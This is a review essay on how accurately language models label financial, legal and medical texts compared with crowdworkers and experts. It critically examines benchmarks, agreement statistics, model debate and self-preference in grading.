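Some of the difficulty lay in combining arithmetic with a rule. Under REFinD's definitions, one company has acquired another if it owns more than 50% of its shares, but the classifiers labelled both a 31% stake and a 100% stake as acquisitions. They also confused the direction of relations. If company A buys company B through its subsidiary, company C, then B is an acquisition and C is a subsidiary, but the classifiers tended to label both as subsidiaries. FinBERT and FLANG, two families of models with extra training on financial text, did not do significantly better than general models. Kaur and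 colleagues attribute this to the models having been trained on financial news rather than on filings.

None of this requires much professional judgement. An educated reader could apply the one-sentence 50% rule after reading it once, and the distinction between employees and board members is also easy to write down. The sentences are demanding, though, averaging 54 words against 36 in TACRED, with the two highlighted items further apart. REFinD therefore mixes at least three kinds of difficulty: knowledge of finance, conventions that a codebook could spell out, and long legal prose. A single accuracy figure cannot separate them, so GPT-4's 64.6% is weak evidence that finance itself is too hard for a model.

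### Would a better-run crowd have done as well?

In early rounds of annotation for REFinD, some crowdworkers misread the task and chose "founder of" for anyone in a high position, such as a chief executive. Kaur and colleagues then added examples to the options, so that "employee of" also listed "CEO, President, Vice President, Manager". Workers' trust scores still ranged from 0 to 1, and agreement rose when the researchers excluded workers with low scores. They suspected that some of these workers were spammers and that others did not know enough about finance.

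Crowds have also done badly at relation extraction when the subject was not specialised. *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, by Liu, Soderland and colleagues, examined an earlier project's crowd labels for four relations that anyone can understand: a person's nationality, place of birth, place of residence and place of death. The earlier project had screened its workers with control questions and taken the majority of five answers. Its labels had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.50, so half of the relations the crowd reported were wrong.

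Liu and colleagues then trained a new group of MTurk workers to label the same sentences, using an interactive tutorial that explained the rules and corrected every mistake immediately. One rule was to label only what the sentence states, so a person who works in a city does not count as living there, however likely that is. They removed workers who failed most of five screening questions or whose accuracy on later control questions fell below 80%. Precision rose to 0.77 and recall to 0.78. With training, one worker per sentence was more cost-effective than a majority vote of several.

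The researchers judged both sets of labels themselves, on a sample of 200, using the same guidelines they had designed the tutorial around. This favours the trained workers, although annotators are supposed to be trained on the guidelines they are judged by. The experiment shows that crowdworkers can score poorly because they were poorly prepared, even when the task needs no special knowledge. The MTurk workers on REFinD had written instructions and examples, but Kaur and colleagues do not describe any comparable training.

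The way workers' labels are pooled can make an even larger difference. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, 20 workers at a time labelled parts of abstracts from COVID-19 papers as background, purpose, method, finding or other. A simple majority vote was only 44% or 48% accurate, depending on the interface, not far from the crowd's score on REFinD. Removing unreliable workers and weighting the others by their estimated accuracy gave the crowd's best result, 81.5%, which was close to GPT-4's.

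That best result overstates the accuracy to expect from a crowd when there are no gold labels. It was the highest of 48 combinations of interface, screening and pooling method, and the researchers could identify it only by checking against the gold labels. The same method reached 67% with the other interface. A doctoral student in computer science, who knew the labelling scheme well but was not a biomedical expert, scored 85.9%, slightly more than GPT-4's 83.6%. On this task, knowing the scheme well was enough for someone outside the field to match the model.

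Relabelling can expose similar problems in older data. *Re-TACRED* (2021) describes a second round of crowd annotation for all of TACRED, with clearer definitions and better quality checks. Existing classifiers' F1 scores rose by an average of 14.3% on the corrected labels, and many of their supposed errors turned out to be errors in the original gold labels. In medicine, Dumitrache and colleagues found that classifiers trained on pooled crowd labels did as well as those trained on expert labels.

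The first half of Aguda and colleagues' conclusion, that models can replace crowdworkers, holds for crowdworkers like these. It has not been tested against a trained and screened crowd on financial text, and such a crowd could plausibly close much of the 24-point gap. In the COVID-19 study, however, 20 workers cost about $8.50 per abstract and ten runs of GPT-4 cost 61 cents. At those prices, a crowd would be worth paying for only if it were clearly better than the model or good at different things.

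### An index for deciding what an expert should check

If models are cheap but perform worse than experts, it makes sense to keep the labels that are probably right and send the others to an expert. Aguda and colleagues propose a reliability index for this, called LLM-RelIndex. It is based on the idea that some disagreements are worse than others. For example, two annotators who choose "employee of" and "member of" for the same person disagree less than two who choose "employee of" and "founder of".

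The calculation needs a similarity between every pair of labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The following numbers are made up for illustration:

| | employee of | member of | founder of |
|---|---|---|---|
| employee of | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| member of | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| founder of | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

Suppose three annotators, which here are models, label one item. Two choose "employee of" and one chooses "member of". The confidence in each possible label is its average similarity to the three choices:

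- employee of: (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87
- member of: (0.6 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.73
- founder of: (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.37

The index is the highest of these, 0.87, and the item gets the label "employee of". If the third model had chosen "founder of" instead, the index would have been (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.80. It would have been 0.67 if all three models had chosen different labels, and 1 if they had all chosen the same one. A plain vote count would treat the 0.87 and 0.80 cases alike, as two votes against one.

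Allowing for similarity between labels can hide disagreements that matter. An index of 0.87 would be misleadingly high for anyone who needs to separate employees from board members, since the models disagreed about exactly that distinction. Somebody therefore has to choose similarities that suit the purpose of the labels.

Using the index, Aguda and colleagues estimated that about 65% of the labels were reliable enough to keep, which would leave roughly a third for experts. But accuracy did not rise steadily with the index, and it dipped among the 20% of items with the highest scores. Shared mistakes could explain the dip, because an error that all the models make gets the highest possible score. Wrong gold labels could also explain it, if the models agreed on the right answer and were marked wrong. An expert who reviewed only the low-scoring items would miss both problems, so a random sample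 of the high-scoring items needs checking too.

Newer models gave a clearer separation on a simpler financial task. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid numbers in sentences from company annual reports and asked whether a reader could work out each one from the tables and neighbouring sentences. At least two financial experts labelled each of 1,124 numbers as answerable or not, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The experts' Fleiss' kappa was 0.905. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the same numbers.

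| The three models' answers | Items | Majority matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| All "not answerable" | 627 | 626 |
| All "answerable" | 287 | 276 |
| Two "not answerable", one "answerable" | 175 | 164 |
| Two "answerable", one "not answerable" | 35 | 12 |

All three models agreed on 914 items, or 81%, and matched the experts on 902 of them. If experts had reviewed only the 210 items on which the models split, 12 errors would have remained in the whole set, about 1%. When the models split two to one, a majority for "not answerable" was usually right, but one for "answerable" was wrong about two times in three. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that disagreement among models tends to mark the ambiguous items in political science texts.

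The comparison with REFinD is loose, since Zhang and colleagues used newer models and only two labels, and nearly three-quarters of the items were "not answerable". But the texts were also company filings, and financial experts who agreed closely with one another provided the gold labels. When three models agreed on a narrow question with a clear rule, their shared label was almost as good as one from a panel of specialists.

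## Expert-labelled data in finance, medicine and law

In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether four models could do the work of expert annotators. They chose six datasets from finance, medicine and law, including REFinD, that had detailed guidelines and expert labels, and scored each model by how often it picked the experts' label. The same four researchers tested newer models on five of these datasets in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025). Both papers conclude that models cannot directly replace experts. In the first, the models were about a third behind the experts on average.

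### Six kinds of judgement

Two of the datasets come from finance. In REFinD, the annotator again picks the relation between two items, this time from the full list of 22 labels. FOMC is named after the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The annotator decides whether a sentence points to tighter monetary policy (hawkish), looser policy (dovish) or neither (neutral). The guidelines have rules for eight subjects, including energy prices and labour productivity. Some follow from basic economics, such as the rule that rising inflation is hawkish and rising unemployment dovish. Others are harder to guess, such as the rule that a rise in bank reserves is hawkish, since central banks usually add reserves when loosening policy.

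The medical datasets are AP-Relation and CODA-19. AP-Relation pairs an assessment from a patient's daily progress notes with one part of the treatment plan in those notes. The annotator decides whether that part of the plan addresses the patient's main problem (direct), a complication or another listed problem (indirect), an unrelated problem (neither) or no medical problem (not relevant). If a patient has pneumonia, antibiotics for it would be direct, and treatment for kidney failure caused by the pneumonia would be indirect. CODA-19 contains abstracts of COVID-19 papers and uses the same five labels as the crowdsourcing study.

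CUAD and FoDS are legal datasets. CUAD is a collection of contracts that dozens of law students, lawyers and machine learning researchers spent a year annotating. Here the annotator reads one clause and picks its type from a list of 32, such as a non-compete clause or a cap on liability. FoDS (Function of Decision Section) comes from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models. The annotator reads one paragraph of a court decision and chooses its function: facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or decree (the order that settles the dispute). *LegalBench* describes identifying these functions as one of the most basic skills in reading cases, and American law schools teach it from the first year.

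The table shows accuracy with the basic prompt. The 2025 study used 200 items per dataset and left out AP-Relation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

| Dataset | Items in 2024 | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD | 500 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| FOMC | 500 | 67.6% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
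| AP-Relation | 73 | 65.8% | – | – |
| CODA-19 | 508 | 79.3% | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| CUAD | 500 | 82.2% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| FoDS | 367 | 44.4% | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Average | | 67.8% | 67.8% | 72.9% |

GPT-4o had the best average in 2024, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (64.9%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (63.9%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (56.7%). The field of a text explains little of the variation in scores, since law has both the highest and the lowest, almost 40 points apart.

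### Longer reasoning before the label

The basic prompt told the model that it was an expert in the field, gave it the guidelines and the text, and asked for a label without an explanation. Tseng and colleagues then tried three common ways of improving a model's answers by having it write more:

- Chain-of-thought: the prompt asks the model to reason step by step before it gives a label.
- Self-consistency: the model does this five times with some randomness switched on, and the most common label wins.
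- Self-refine: the model gives its reasoning and a label, reviews them for problems such as a broken guideline, and then uses its review to write a final answer.

With self-refine, the model must find its own mistakes, while some other reflection methods give it advice based on people's analysis of earlier errors.

In 2024, all three methods raised GPT-4o's average slightly, from 67.8% to 68.7% with chain-of-thought, 69.0% with self-refine and 69.6% with self-consistency, which tripled the cost. Almost half of the gain from self-consistency came from REFinD, where accuracy rose by 5.2 points. The paper marks many of the gains as statistically significant, including one of 0.2 points on CUAD. That gain is one clause out of 500, too small to be significant in any test that compares two methods item by item, so these marks are unreliable.

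The small gains mostly disappeared in the 2025 study. Chain-of-thought lowered the averages of all four ordinary models by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The researchers tried the other two methods on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Self-consistency raised their averages by 0.7 and 0.2 points, and self-refine lowered them by 1.4 and 0.3.

These averages combine tasks with different results. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy on CUAD and FoDS for every model the researchers tried it on, in both years. Results on REFinD were mixed, but some gains were large. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, rose from 59.0% to 65.0% with self-consistency. Written reasoning may help on REFinD because its rules take several steps to apply, such as working out which company owns which. Matching a clause to a definition may not need such reasoning, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to switch from a correct first choice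 to a wrong one.

Reasoning models also had only a small measurable advantage. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini with the best non-reasoning model on each dataset, with and without chain-of-thought. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two of the 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the best chain-of-thought result, on REFinD and CODA-19. One would be expected by chance if the models were equally good.

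Reasoning models may still be better than ordinary ones. With only 200 items per dataset, the test can easily miss a real difference, and even a lead of 5.5 points on REFinD was not significant (p = 0.135). The reasoning model also had to meet a demanding standard, which was to beat whichever ordinary model did best on that dataset. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 4.2 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best single ordinary model.

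### Discussion between models

When human annotators disagree, they often talk the case over. Tseng and colleagues imitated this with groups of three models:

1. Each model labels the item separately, using chain-of-thought.
2. If all three labels match, that label is final.
3. If they differ, each model receives everyone's labels and reasoning and labels the item again. The prompt allows it to keep its own label if the others' reasons do not convince it.
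4. The models repeat this for up to two rounds. If they still disagree, the majority label wins.

In results from 2024, a group of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did only slightly better than the average of its members, and worse than the best single model, which was usually GPT-4o. On AP-Relation, discussion among the models sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers argue that a group is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which model will do best.

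In the 2025 study, accuracy rose with each round of discussion on all five datasets, and discussion beat a majority vote on the three initial labels. Groups that included a reasoning model did better than a group of three non-reasoning models. Fewer than ten items still had conflicting labels after two rounds.

Agreement among the models, measured by Fleiss' kappa, also rose with each round and ended close to perfect. This is poor evidence of reliability, since the models had read one another's answers. Even on FoDS, they agreed almost completely by the end, although each had been right less than half the time when working alone. Using agreement after discussion to decide which labels to trust would have badly misled a researcher.

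The researchers also estimated the best result that discussion could achieve. They assumed that a group can reach the correct label only if at least one of its members proposed it at the start. Suppose that, out of 200 items, all three models are right on 120, two are right on 20, one is right on 20 and none is right on 40. A majority vote gets the first 140 items right, or 70%. A perfect discussion would add the 20 items on which one model had the answer and reach 80%. The last 40 would stay wrong however long the models talked. (This is an approximation, because a model could in principle think of a new and correct label halfway through.)

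The real groups did better than the majority vote but often fell short of this limit. On FoDS, which the researchers examined in detail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether or not it was right. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but sometimes gave up correct ones. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had also tended to drop correct answers and follow the other models. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may be overconfident, or that their arguments may be persuasive even when they are wrong. In either case, the outcome would depend on the model least likely to change its label, which helps only if that model is usually right.

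### How far models are behind experts

The claim that models are a third behind experts comes from subtracting GPT-4o's 2024 average of 67.8% from 100%, which leaves 32.2 points. This gives the experts a perfect score on their own answer key, which a second expert would not have reached.

For some of the datasets, we can roughly estimate what a second person would score. About 6% of REFinD's gold labels are wrong, so even a perfect annotator would score only about 94%. Against CODA-19's labels, the doctoral student in the crowdsourcing study scored 85.9%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.5%, though on a different sample. If a second expert averaged 85% across the five datasets, which is only a guess, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 12 points behind and GPT-4o 17.

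The average also depends heavily on FoDS. Without it, GPT-4o's average in 2024 would have been 72.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 2025 would have been 79.5%.

Some of the tasks were harder for the models than for the original annotators. The rules for AP-Relation refer to problems mentioned anywhere in the day's progress note, but the prompt contained only the assessment and one part of the plan, so a model could not tell whether a problem appeared elsewhere in the note. In CUAD, the prompt allowed one label per clause, but some clauses fit several. For instance, a clause that grants a perpetual licence matches the definitions of both "License Grant" and "Irrevocable or Perpetual License".

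The models also had less preparation than human annotators usually get. Tseng and colleagues used one prompt template for all datasets, with no worked examples, to test how models perform without special adjustment. They acknowledge that better prompts could raise the scores, as the revised guidelines did for disease names.

Chance matters for single datasets but can't explain the whole gap. For an accuracy of p on n items, the 95% margin of error is about

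1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 67% on 200 items has a margin of error of 6.5 points in either direction. For AP-Relation, which has 73 items, the margin is 11 points, so its results are hardly enough to rank the models. With the same guidelines, GPT-4o scored 79.3% on one sample of CODA-19 and 74.0% on the other, a difference larger than most of the effects the researchers were looking for. Averages are more precise, with a margin of about 3 points for GPT-4o's average over all 1,000 items in 2025.

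Most of these problems make the gap look larger than it is. However, the datasets were public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would make the gap look smaller. On balance, a third is probably too high an estimate even for these models, which all date from early 2025 or before. But GPT-4o, at 68% on FOMC or REFinD, was very unlikely to be as good as a careful specialist.

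### Why FoDS scores stayed below 50%

On CODA-19, accuracy in the 2025 study ranged from 63.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 84.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On FoDS, all six models scored between 43% and 47%, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven labels, and the two reasoning models were no better than the rest. The models could therefore do a good deal of the task, but something kept the better ones from scoring much higher than the others.

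Tseng and colleagues suspected that models lack the knowledge and reasoning ability needed for expert annotation, since chain-of-thought and similar methods helped so little. But a lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to be the problem. The same models scored above 80% on CUAD, and the researchers note that language models had already passed professional exams. Newer models have even more legal knowledge. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.9% on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Answering exam questions isn't the same as labelling paragraphs, but it should require knowing what a legal rule is.

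The prompt may instead have lacked the conventions that the original annotators followed. It defined each of the seven labels in a sentence and had no rule for paragraphs that fit more than one. A paragraph such as "The trial court dismissed the claim because nobody had signed the contract. We agree." could be procedural history, analysis or conclusion, and legal training would not tell an annotator which label to use in a particular project.

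Other projects define these labels differently. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) used five similar labels for court decisions about company reorganisations. They reserved "Conclusion" for the final outcome of an argument and usually labelled conclusions reached along the way as "Analysis". FoDS defines a conclusion as the court's answer to a question before it, which could include many of those intermediate conclusions.

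People also disagree about such labels even after training. The annotators in Brena and colleagues' study were two law students with a background in tax and corporate law, who received six hours of training and worked through three practice cases. On the ten decisions that both labelled, a version of Krippendorff's alpha for marked passages was 0.88 for background facts, 0.72 for conclusions, 0.61 for rules, 0.57 for analysis and 0.45 for procedural history. The students chose where each passage began and ended as well as its label, so part of the disagreement is about boundaries. Even so, these figures make it unlikely that a second lawyer would score close to 100% on FoDS.

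Missing context could have the same effect as missing conventions. *LegalBench* asks for the function of a paragraph "in the context of the entire decision", but the model sees only that paragraph. A court may repeat the facts in the middle of its analysis, and a reader who sees only that passage might reasonably label it "facts". Mistakes in the gold labels would also limit every model's measured accuracy.

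Missing conventions, missing context and faulty labels all fit the results better than a lack of knowledge does. They would explain why models from three companies reached about the same score, and why longer reasoning did not help, since a model cannot work out a project's private rules by reasoning for longer. The contrast with CUAD also supports this, because the CUAD part of the prompt defined all 32 types of clause and stated several decisions specific to that dataset, such as counting early termination fees as "liquidated damages". Contract clauses may also be easier to label, because they often contain the words of their own label. Giving a second lawyer the same paragraphs and prompt would test this directly. If the lawyer also scored around 50%, the problem would lie in the prompt or the labels. Neither study by Tseng and colleagues included such a test.

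### Newer models on financial text

Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, tested two newer models on 1,000 FOMC sentences, using short definitions and no examples. GPT-6 Luna labelled 66% of the sentences correctly. Jev, which returns a probability for each possible label instead of writing an answer, labelled 73% correctly. These results show no visible progress over earlier scores of about 68% for GPT-4o and 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

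This is surprising, because GPT-6 Luna was more than 20 points better than the original ChatGPT on the Zurich tweets. It also scored 96% on the sentiment of sentences from financial news, so financial language in general was not the problem. But the comparison with the older models is loose, because GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model and the prompt lacked the detailed rules that Tseng and colleagues had included. A model that was not given the rule about bank reserves would probably mislabel those sentences, and being better at economics might make the mistake more likely. Stronger models with the full rules may well do better.

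On three other financial tasks, Liu, Huang and Yang compared the two models with versions of the much smaller FinBERT fine-tuned on labels for each task.

| Task | Fine-tuned FinBERT | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of analysts' reports | 93% | 79% | 81% |
| Statements about the future in company filings | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| Environmental, social and governance topics | 99% | 94% | 94% |

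In the task on statements about the future, annotators labelled each statement as specific or non-specific. The fine-tuned classifier, FinBERT, correctly identified 91% of the non-specific statements, compared with 65% for Jev and 53% for GPT-6 Luna. FinBERT is unlikely to contain more financial knowledge than GPT-6 Luna. If its training data did not include the test sentences, its advantage probably came from learning how these particular annotators applied this distinction.

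### Learning the rules from disagreements with people

If missing conventions are the problem, a model should improve when it can learn them from labelled examples. In October 2026, Ke and colleagues tested a system designed to do this, ANT-OR, on their seven datasets, which have five human labels per item. Three copies of a model label each item with separate prompts, and a fourth compares their reasoning and picks the final label. The system learns from 200 items in each dataset before the researchers test it on 1,000 others.

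During practice, a label counts as wrong if fewer than two of the five people chose it. The system then looks up two similar items that it labelled correctly and asks the model what separates them from the mistake. The answer becomes a written rule, which Ke and colleagues call contrastive knowledge, and the system keeps it only if at least two mistakes support it. When the system labels a new item, it adds the most relevant rules and examples to the prompt. It also works out which of the copies caused each mistake and rewrites that copy's instructions, but discards the change if accuracy does not improve.

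One task was to sort payments into categories such as food, transport and daily necessities. One payment went to a convenience store but was titled "Personal Transfer Receipt". All five people labelled it daily necessities. Without practice, the group of models labelled it a money transfer because of the word "transfer". After practice, the system had a rule that the merchant's name outweighs the payment's description when the name clearly shows the type of business, and it chose the same label as the people. This rule is a convention, since either label would be reasonable without it.

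Average accuracy across the seven datasets was as follows. "SPO" is an existing method that also rewrites prompts using labelled examples.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, chain-of-thought | 64.1% |
| Group of models, no practice | 65.4% |
| One model, SPO | 69.8% |
| Group of models, SPO | 70.2% |
| ANT-OR | 74.7% |
| Human annotators | 88.9% |

Using several models instead of one made a difference of about a point or less. Learning from human labels made a much larger difference, and a single model that learned from them beat a group of models without that training. When Ke and colleagues removed the written rules from ANT-OR, its accuracy on the four text datasets fell from 71.8% to 68.1%.

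The human score is slightly generous because a person's label counted as correct if one of the other four people agreed with it, while a model's label needed two people to agree. Ke and colleagues also report that ANT-OR came within two points of human consistency on Fleiss' kappa, but they calculated this by adding the model to the five people as a sixth annotator, so the result mostly reflects the people's agreement with one another. On one image task, adding a model that was right only 40% of the time still gave a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the people alone.

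In this study, models that debated their answers averaged 59.8% on three of the text tasks, compared with 66.7% for one model using chain-of-thought, and cost about ten times as much. Ke and colleagues found that the debating models drifted off task and settled on a shared answer whether or not it was right. Discussion did improve results in the 2025 study, where the three participants were different models. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less likely to correct one another.

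The datasets differ from the six that Tseng and colleagues used, and they do not test expert knowledge. Two are medical, but none of the ten annotators had a medical degree, and Ke and colleagues state that the tasks do not require one. ANT-OR nearly matched the human annotators on the medical privacy task, with 93.5% against 93.9%. On marking medical terms, it reached 35.9% against their 82.8%, so models can perform far worse than people on medical text even when those people are not medical experts.

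## Medical and legal texts read by several experts

Tseng and colleagues compared models with a single set of expert labels for each dataset, so they had no score for a second expert. In other studies, several people labelled the same texts, which shows how often they disagree. The best models often come close to the human level of agreement on average. They still do much worse on some questions, often not clearly because they lack medical or legal knowledge.

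### Filling in forms from hospital reports

Doctors record many of their findings in prose reports, which researchers have to turn into tables before they can analyse them. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 downloadable models on this task. The reports came from hospitals in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic and were in Dutch, English or Czech. One set described brain scans from a memory clinic, and the rest were pathology reports on tumours. The models filled in 4 to 25 fields per report, such as the thickness of a melanoma or the number of small bleeds in the brain.

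The researchers ran every model with six kinds of prompt. The most successful was a "prompt graph", which splits the form into a chain of smaller questions in which earlier answers determine the next one. They scored fields with fixed labels by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers for each label, averaged over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. They scored numbers by plain accuracy and free text by similarity of meaning, and used the same measures for agreement between people.

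| Reports | Best model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer spread to the liver (Dutch) | 0.89 | – |
| Liver tumours (Dutch) | 0.95 | – |
| Neurodegenerative disease (Dutch) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (English) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (Dutch) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma (Dutch) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcoma (Czech) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The best model scored higher than the human agreement figure in three of the five sets that have both. The model's score measures how well it matches the final consensus labels, while the human figure measures how well two individuals match each other, so a higher score does not mean the model is better than the people. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 =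 82% of the time. A model that is right 82% of the time would equal their agreement but make almost twice as many mistakes as either of them.

The annotators were also less senior than the paper's term "domain experts" suggests. Three final-year medical students labelled the brain-scan reports. Only 100 of the 947 reports had two readers, and a neuroradiologist helped to settle their disagreements. PhD students labelled most of the Dutch tumour reports whose annotators the paper describes.

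The models' scores are slightly optimistic because each is the best result from 90 combinations of model and prompt, chosen on the same reports used for scoring. The highest score was for liver tumours, where one PhD student set the gold labels and the researchers revised both the labels and the prompt when they found gaps or ambiguities. Revising both is sensible, but it makes them fit each other unusually well.

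The three specialised medical models scored lower on average (0.73) than general models of 4 to 40 billion parameters (0.77) and those above 150 billion (0.78). The comparison is not entirely fair, because two of the medical models were versions of the older Llama 3, but it gives no sign that more medical knowledge would have helped the general models.

### The fields where models fell behind

The averages combine fields on which the best model did very well with others on which it did badly.

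| Field | Best model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of melanoma | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Ulceration of melanoma | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Sarcoma in blood vessels | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Microbleeds in the brain | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Abnormalities on SWI scans | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Splinter infarcts (a type of small stroke) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| More than one primary melanoma | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Report revision, melanoma | 0.30 | 0.59 |

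Spaanderman and colleagues attribute the low scores to fields that require context or draw on information from different parts of a report. The SWI field is an example. SWI is a type of MRI scan that shows microbleeds, and the model was very good at reporting microbleeds. But a report may say only that there are no microbleeds, and the annotator must then infer that the SWI scan was normal, as shown in a worked example in one version of the prompt. This inference requires some knowledge of brain scans, and knowing that annotators on this project are expected to fill in the field even when the report does not mention SWI.

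Missing information causes a related difficulty. For most findings on the brain scans, the model had to choose between "present", "explicitly absent" and "not mentioned". Its splinter infarct score was 0.67, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.67. A model gets this balanced accuracy if it always labels two of the three categories correctly and never the third ((1 + 1 + 0) / 3), so it probably missed one rare label completely. Its results for microbleeds, which used the same three labels, show that it had no general problem telling "explicitly absent" from "not mentioned".

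At least one gap between the model and the people may come from the prompt. Radiologists rate shrinkage of the brain's cortex from 0 to 3, sometimes for each lobe and sometimes only overall. The prompt included a rule to use the overall rating for the frontal lobe if the report gave no separate one, but did not repeat the rule for the other lobes. The model scored 0.91 and the people 0.92 for the frontal lobe, compared with 0.73 and 0.94 for the occipital lobe. The missing rule is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap was only 0.04 for the parietal lobe, which also lacked the rule.

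Difficult cases alone are unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.30 for "report revision". If the field was scored by balanced accuracy, random guessing would average 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The model probably applied a different definition from the annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another.

### Physicians and models grading the same answers

A fairer way to compare models with people is to score each person against the consensus of the others. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, did this with ten physicians. Five small or low-cost models first filled in the missing word or phrase in 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. The physicians and nine models then labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The instructions settled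 some borderline cases. For the vitamin needed for blood clotting, for example, "phylloquinone" is correct because it is another name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is incorrect because it is too general.

All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. When the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average rose to 0.71. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, and GPT-5.4 Mini had 0.62. Against the fairer benchmark of 0.71, Gemini 3 Flash was slightly below the average physician, by a margin that could be due to chance. Both models would have looked better than a physician if the benchmark had been the agreement between pairs.

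These results probably understate what models could do, since the nine models were mostly small or cheap and ran with little or no reasoning. The physicians could also abstain on answers outside their expertise, and the researchers excluded those abstentions from the kappas, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini labelled every answer. On the other hand, all raters saw a reference answer for guidance, which made the task easier than judging a medical claim from knowledge alone.

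Five of the nine models rated answers that included their own. Four of them marked their own answers as correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4 points stricter. In five of six comparisons, models also favoured answers from another model in the same family, such as Gemini. But the researchers did not subtract each model's general leniency, so a model that marked everyone's answers generously would also appear to favour itself.

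Either kind of bias could distort a ranking. According to the physicians, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano 57%. A bias of 16 points in favour of the weaker model would reverse their order.

The median physician abstained on 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, and the two best never abstained. Abstaining so rarely is not necessarily a fault, because the instructions allowed abstention only for a lack of medical expertise, and a model may know more specialties than any one physician. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the answers, and its labels did not indicate which ones a person should check.

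### Why agreement ranges from 0.66 to 0.96

Grading an answer is a form of annotation, since the grader assigns a label or score by written rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models as graders. In 13 of these studies that reported how often the model agreed with human experts, the rate ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

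The highest agreement rate came from four models that together scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Another study reached 0.89 by splitting summaries of hospital stays into 13,290 separate statements and checking each one. In both cases the models had a narrow question and something definite to check against. Agreement was lower, at 0.73, for responses in mental health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. The lowest rate, 0.66, was for matching biomedical terms to standard concepts. The model had to decide whether each match was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated, and such fine distinctions leave more room for error even though the task is not especially subjective.

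Several of the highest rates came from groups of models, which Li and colleagues take as support for combining models. But the groups worked on different tasks from the single models, so the tasks may explain the difference. In the German study, the best group of five models had almost exactly the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers had picked the group for its performance on the same questions.

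The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. In one of the reviewed studies, a model agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure accepts either label when experts split two to one, so the 83% alone would greatly overstate the model's reliability.

The review also compared kappas from ten studies, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The study with the lowest kappa reported 80% raw agreement. All these figures come from studies that checked their models against experts and published the result, so unchecked models may perform worse.

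### Sentences from court opinions

Lawyers who argue about the meaning of a phrase in a statute look for earlier decisions that explain it. In *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 256 sentences from court opinions by how much they help explain such a phrase. A sentence has "high value" if it explains the phrase explicitly and "no value" if it adds nothing to the statute, with "certain value" and "potential value" in between. The prompt included several pages of guidelines originally written for law students.

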